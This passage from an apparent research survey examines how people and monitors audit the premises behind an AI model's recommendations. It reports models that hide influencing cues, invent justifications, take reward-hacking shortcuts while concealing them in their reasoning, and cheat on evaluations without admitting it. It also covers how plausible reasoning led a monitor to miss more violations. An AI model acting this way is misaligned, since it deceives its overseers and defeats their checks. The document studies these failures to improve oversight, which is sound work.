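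The first group found their format easier to use and more useful, by about 0.4 points out of 7 on each scale. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the ordinary format, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would have given 50%. Only 13 of the 37 people in the first group recognized at least one of the two wrong solutions, compared with 24 of the 43 in the other group. This difference could also be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that labeled premises help.

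These results are also a reason to discount the ratings that ReasonDiag received, since people can prefer a format without catching more errors. But the results don't show that labels are harmful, because the two groups read different texts. The model had written the labeled solutions separately, and they were about three times as long because every step repeated its context. Schröppel suggests that the length may have canceled out the benefit of the structure.

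Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, instead varied whether readers had a fact they needed. They showed people a question, a model's answer and a passage supporting it. One question asked which non-Swedish actress starred in *The Light Between Oceans*. The model's answer was Alicia Vikander, and the passage confirmed that she was in the film but didn't mention that she is Swedish. Some participants also received a second passage with the missing fact.

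People agreed with 61% of the wrong answers without the second passage and 47% with it, an improvement that is only just significant by the study's own standard. Their agreement with right answers stayed at about 88%. People also seemed more confident in their mistaken judgments when they had the second passage, but that result was not significant by the same standard. Highlighting the relevant sentences didn't reduce agreement with wrong answers.

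So an audit has to do more than find the missing premise. Even if someone adds "the trial's patients were all under sixty" to the hospital argument, many readers may still accept S1. The overseer also has to connect that line with the age of the hospital's own patients.

Supplying an argument at all can also do harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictional model, with or without explanations. Explanations made people rely more on the model both when it was right and when it was wrong. An overseer should therefore compare a list of premises with both the same argument in prose and the answer alone.

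A proper test would use the same sentences in every version. One group would read the hospital argument as a paragraph and another would read it as a list. Some copies would contain a planted fault, and readers would have to name any fault they reported. If 39% of readers notice an omission in prose, as in Park's experiment, and 50% would notice it in a list, the test would need about 320 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller difference would require more readers.

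### Asking for missing premises

Readers can also list the assumptions themselves. American intelligence analysts do this in an exercise called the key assumptions check. A team writes down its current judgment and every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the judgment to hold. The team then asks why it believes each premise and what circumstances would make that premise false. A CIA training guide illustrates the exercise with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when investigators were looking for a white van but the killers were driving a blue car.

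The example shows the check's purpose, but whoever chose it already knew which assumption was false. No controlled experiment appears to have measured how many false or missing assumptions the check finds. The fault-tree results offer some indirect support for it, because people who write their own list first have not yet seen a list that makes them overlook other possibilities. But analysts who check their own reasoning may fill in missing premises without noticing, as students of argument mapping do.

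Experiments on models give a better idea of what a direct request for missing premises might achieve. Park and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same chains and the same general question as their human readers. Newer versions have since surpassed those two models. The six models caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details. Repeating the question helped little. In a smaller test with five attempts at each chain, the checker caught every contradiction on every attempt but missed 58% of the omissions all five times.

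Changing the question made much more difference. Park and colleagues compared three prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Clean chains flagged | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Any of the three faults, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| The same, and especially a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

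Defining the faults in the second prompt more than doubled the share of omissions caught, with no increase in false alarms. With the third prompt, which put extra emphasis on missing premises, the model caught a few more but flagged half of the clean arguments. If 20 arguments in 100 had a missing premise and the rest were clean, the second prompt would catch about 16 of the 20 and raise 16 false alarms, while the third would catch 18 and raise 40. The overseer would have to read and dismiss 24 more false alarms to find two more omissions.

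Nobody has yet tested the three questions on people. Park's readers answered only the general one, so 39.4% is an estimate of how often people notice a missing premise without being told to look for one.

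## Whether the listed premises are the ones the model relied on

Suppose the overseer finds that the trial report supports P1, a price list supports P2, and the trial's patients resemble the hospital's. The board now has good reason to switch to B. But the model may have recommended B for a reason that isn't on the list. Perhaps it read an email in which the head pharmacist favored B, and then chose premises that supported B.

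The board doesn't need to know whether the model relied on the listed premises to decide about B, because the premises and steps are just as good whatever led the model to write them. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a user can check the support for a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. They distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which describes how the model actually reached its answer.

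Faithfulness matters when the hospital wants to trust the model's answers to other questions. Next month the hospital may ask about forty other drugs and check none of the answers. The model could list the same five lines whether it recommended B because of the trial or because of the pharmacist's email. Relying on the trial would be a good sign for the other answers, but a model that relied on the email may recommend a worse drug whenever the pharmacist prefers it.

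The model's reasons can also matter to a decision about B when the audit of the argument is incomplete. Suppose ten trials have compared the two drugs and B did better in three. A model that started from its conclusion could list only those three, and every line of its argument would be true. A thorough overseer would find the other seven, but one short of time may look for them only after learning that the model tends to agree with the pharmacist.

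### Influences that models leave out

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue to the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and checking whether the model mentions the cue when its answer changes. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing cues could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

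Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked separately at the reasoning a model writes before it answers and the answer it gives the user. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions that came with misleading hints, and in 10,506 cases they gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched both texts for words associated with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
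|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

By this measure, someone reading only the answer would see no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases. The word search is crude, though, because long reasoning can contain words like "pattern" or "source" for unrelated reasons. Many of the visible answers were also a single letter, so they left out all the reasons, not only the hint.

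An invented justification is a worse problem for an auditor. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one answer, but its response gave the one in the hint. The justification in its response was that diabetics pass more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to form a crust on the catheter. This mechanism did not appear anywhere in its reasoning.

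Models that use tools also encounter influences that the user never typed. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, along with clues to the user's views. The clue was either in the user's message or in a document that a tool returned. It either stated the view outright or left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history.

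Among answers that matched the user's view, every model recorded a decision to tailor its answer less often when the clue to that view came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the view. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure. Answers matched the user's view only about half the time, so some matches may be coincidences, with no tailoring to record. Still, disclosure was worse when the clue came through a tool, and the hospital's model would probably use one to find the pharmacist's email.

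*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of loan, job and university applications that differed in one respect. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, as too high in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. It did not cite religion in either response. The average effect was small, with applicants from minority religions approved 3.7 percentage points more often, but the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. An auditor who read only one of the decisions could find the debt ratio accurate and relevant but could not tell that religion had changed the outcome.

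### Changing the inputs

An overseer can use the same method on the hospital's question. If the model recommends A once the pharmacist's email is removed, the email mattered and the list left it out. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a related test for the reasons a model does give: change the factors the model called decisive in its chain of thought. The overseer could tell the model that B costs three times as much as A. P2 would then be false, and the argument for switching should no longer hold. If the model still recommends B and gives a new reason, it probably wasn't relying on the price.

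Each version needs several runs, because a model's answers vary by chance. The test can also miss a real influence. If the email and the trial were each enough on their own, removing the email won't change the answer. And someone has to think of the email before they can remove it, which is the same difficulty people have with unstated premises. Arcuschin and colleagues partly address this by having another model read the applications and suggest details that might matter.

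Asking the model is easier but less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five sometimes cheated. When asked afterwards, they identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

Reading the model's full reasoning can make an auditor miss more violations. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it could also read the chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not disclose the number of records or explain the increase, but a plausible explanation of a bad action may have made the monitor less likely to flag it.

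All these rates depend on what counts as faithful. In a companion paper by Young, *Lie to Me* (2026), one classifier rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6%. Exame also reports work by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations marked unfaithful for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures. The hospital's case could be similar. If the email led the model to look up the trial, and the trial then led it to its conclusion, the model relied on P1 even though the list omits the email.

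### Reasoning compared with later justification

In September 2026, researchers compared what models write before a verdict with what they write to defend it. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas in which neither choice was clearly right. They put the reasoning and the justification through the same procedure separately:

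1. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the type of argument, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule.
2. The judge adapted the standard critical questions for that type to the dilemma.
3. The model that had written the argument answered the questions.
4. Two judge models scored the answers for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency.

For every model whose reasoning could be classified, the type of argument in the reasoning differed from the type in the justification given to the user in at least 20% of dilemmas. For Llama 3.3, it differed in 42%. The most common argument in both texts was that an action serves some value. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. For instance, a model might decide that breaking a promise would be disloyal, then tell the user that it would cause harm.

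This is a rough measure of faithfulness. A single judge assigned all the labels, so some mismatches could come from inconsistent labeling, although random errors would be unlikely to double the share of one type. An act can be both disloyal and harmful, so two different arguments may both reflect what the model considered. Two arguments of the same type can also rest on different premises. The model wrote both texts, so neither directly records what produced the verdict.

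Henselmans and colleagues could not get the original reasoning for every model. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so they scored only its justifications. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they used the providers' summaries, which can misreport the reasoning. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large have no separate reasoning channel, so they asked these models to write their reasoning out. They had the original reasoning for the other four models, and the type of argument still changed in 21% to 23% of dilemmas, so the summaries don't explain the result.

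Defenses usually failed because of insufficient grounds and almost never because of irrelevance. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for 68% of the failures. Answers with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong ones but used words like "might" and "could" more often. The scoring can't show whether a model that qualifies its claim is being evasive or honest.

The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had both texts when defending the reasoning but only the justification when defending the justification, which may explain the difference.

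### When training rewards or penalizes what a model states

A model that is rewarded whenever an auditor finds no fault in its premises can learn to find better evidence or to list only premises that the auditor will accept. Suppose the auditor keeps objecting that P2 has no source. The model could find a price list to cite, or it could delete P2 and reword P3 as "a hospital should use the safer of two drugs", which many readers would accept. In the second case, the model would still be assuming that the hospital can afford B, but that assumption would no longer be listed for the auditor to check.

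Something similar happened by accident at Google, according to the company's October 2026 account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, also affected its written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

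In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the change in the other run. The run was small and not part of any production model's training, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" left most misbehavior in place and made models hide their intent. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on the reasoning and suggested that a separate model could rewrite it for users.

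Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to ensure that a model lists the premises it relied on. In another part of Anthropic's 2025 study, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed a hint. According to Exame, the models often invented justifications for those answers instead of saying they had used the hint.

Other training has made arguments easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to train a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, could judge. They also trained the model to write convincing wrong solutions, and the verifier to tell these from right ones. Zhang and colleagues note that the training also made solutions easier for people to check under time pressure. However, the model was less accurate, solving 60% of grade-school problems compared with 80% for one trained only to be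 correct.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models, a solver and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it. In their experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained much like Kirchner's. They used small models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

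These results are compatible with Google's because the rewards depended on different things. Google's model could avoid part of its penalty by changing what it wrote. In a prover-verifier game, the trainers know the right answers, so they can teach the verifier to reject convincing arguments for wrong answers, and a trick that hides a fault stops working once the verifier learns to spot it.

Prover-verifier training also doesn't require a model's stated reasons to be the ones it relied on. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer, even if it replaces all the solver's reasons. A translated argument could help the board decide about drug B, but it would be poor evidence of how the solver would choose among other drugs.

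Training can improve disclosure as well. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, taught a model to admit when a cue had influenced it. They then gave it further training that rewarded wrong answers suggested by other cues, and compared it with models that had not had the first lesson:

| Training before the rewards | Responses that exploited a cue undetected | How often the model admitted a cue's influence |
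|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 10% |
| To resist bias | 99% | 1% |
| To admit influence | 6% | 94% |

The lesson worked mainly by getting the model to state that it was using the cue. A monitor could then detect that use, which an overseer needs to know about to decide whether to trust the model elsewhere.

Both kinds of training relied on information that the hospital lacks. Kirchner's team knew the right answers, and Turpin's team knew which cues it had planted. Outside mathematics, developers could withhold the reward for a premise until someone has checked it against a document, which would make it harder for a model to earn reward with a false one. They could also change the inputs and reward the model for naming whatever affects its advice, much as *Position* proposes. It is unclear whether a model trained this way would also name influences that nobody had thought to vary.
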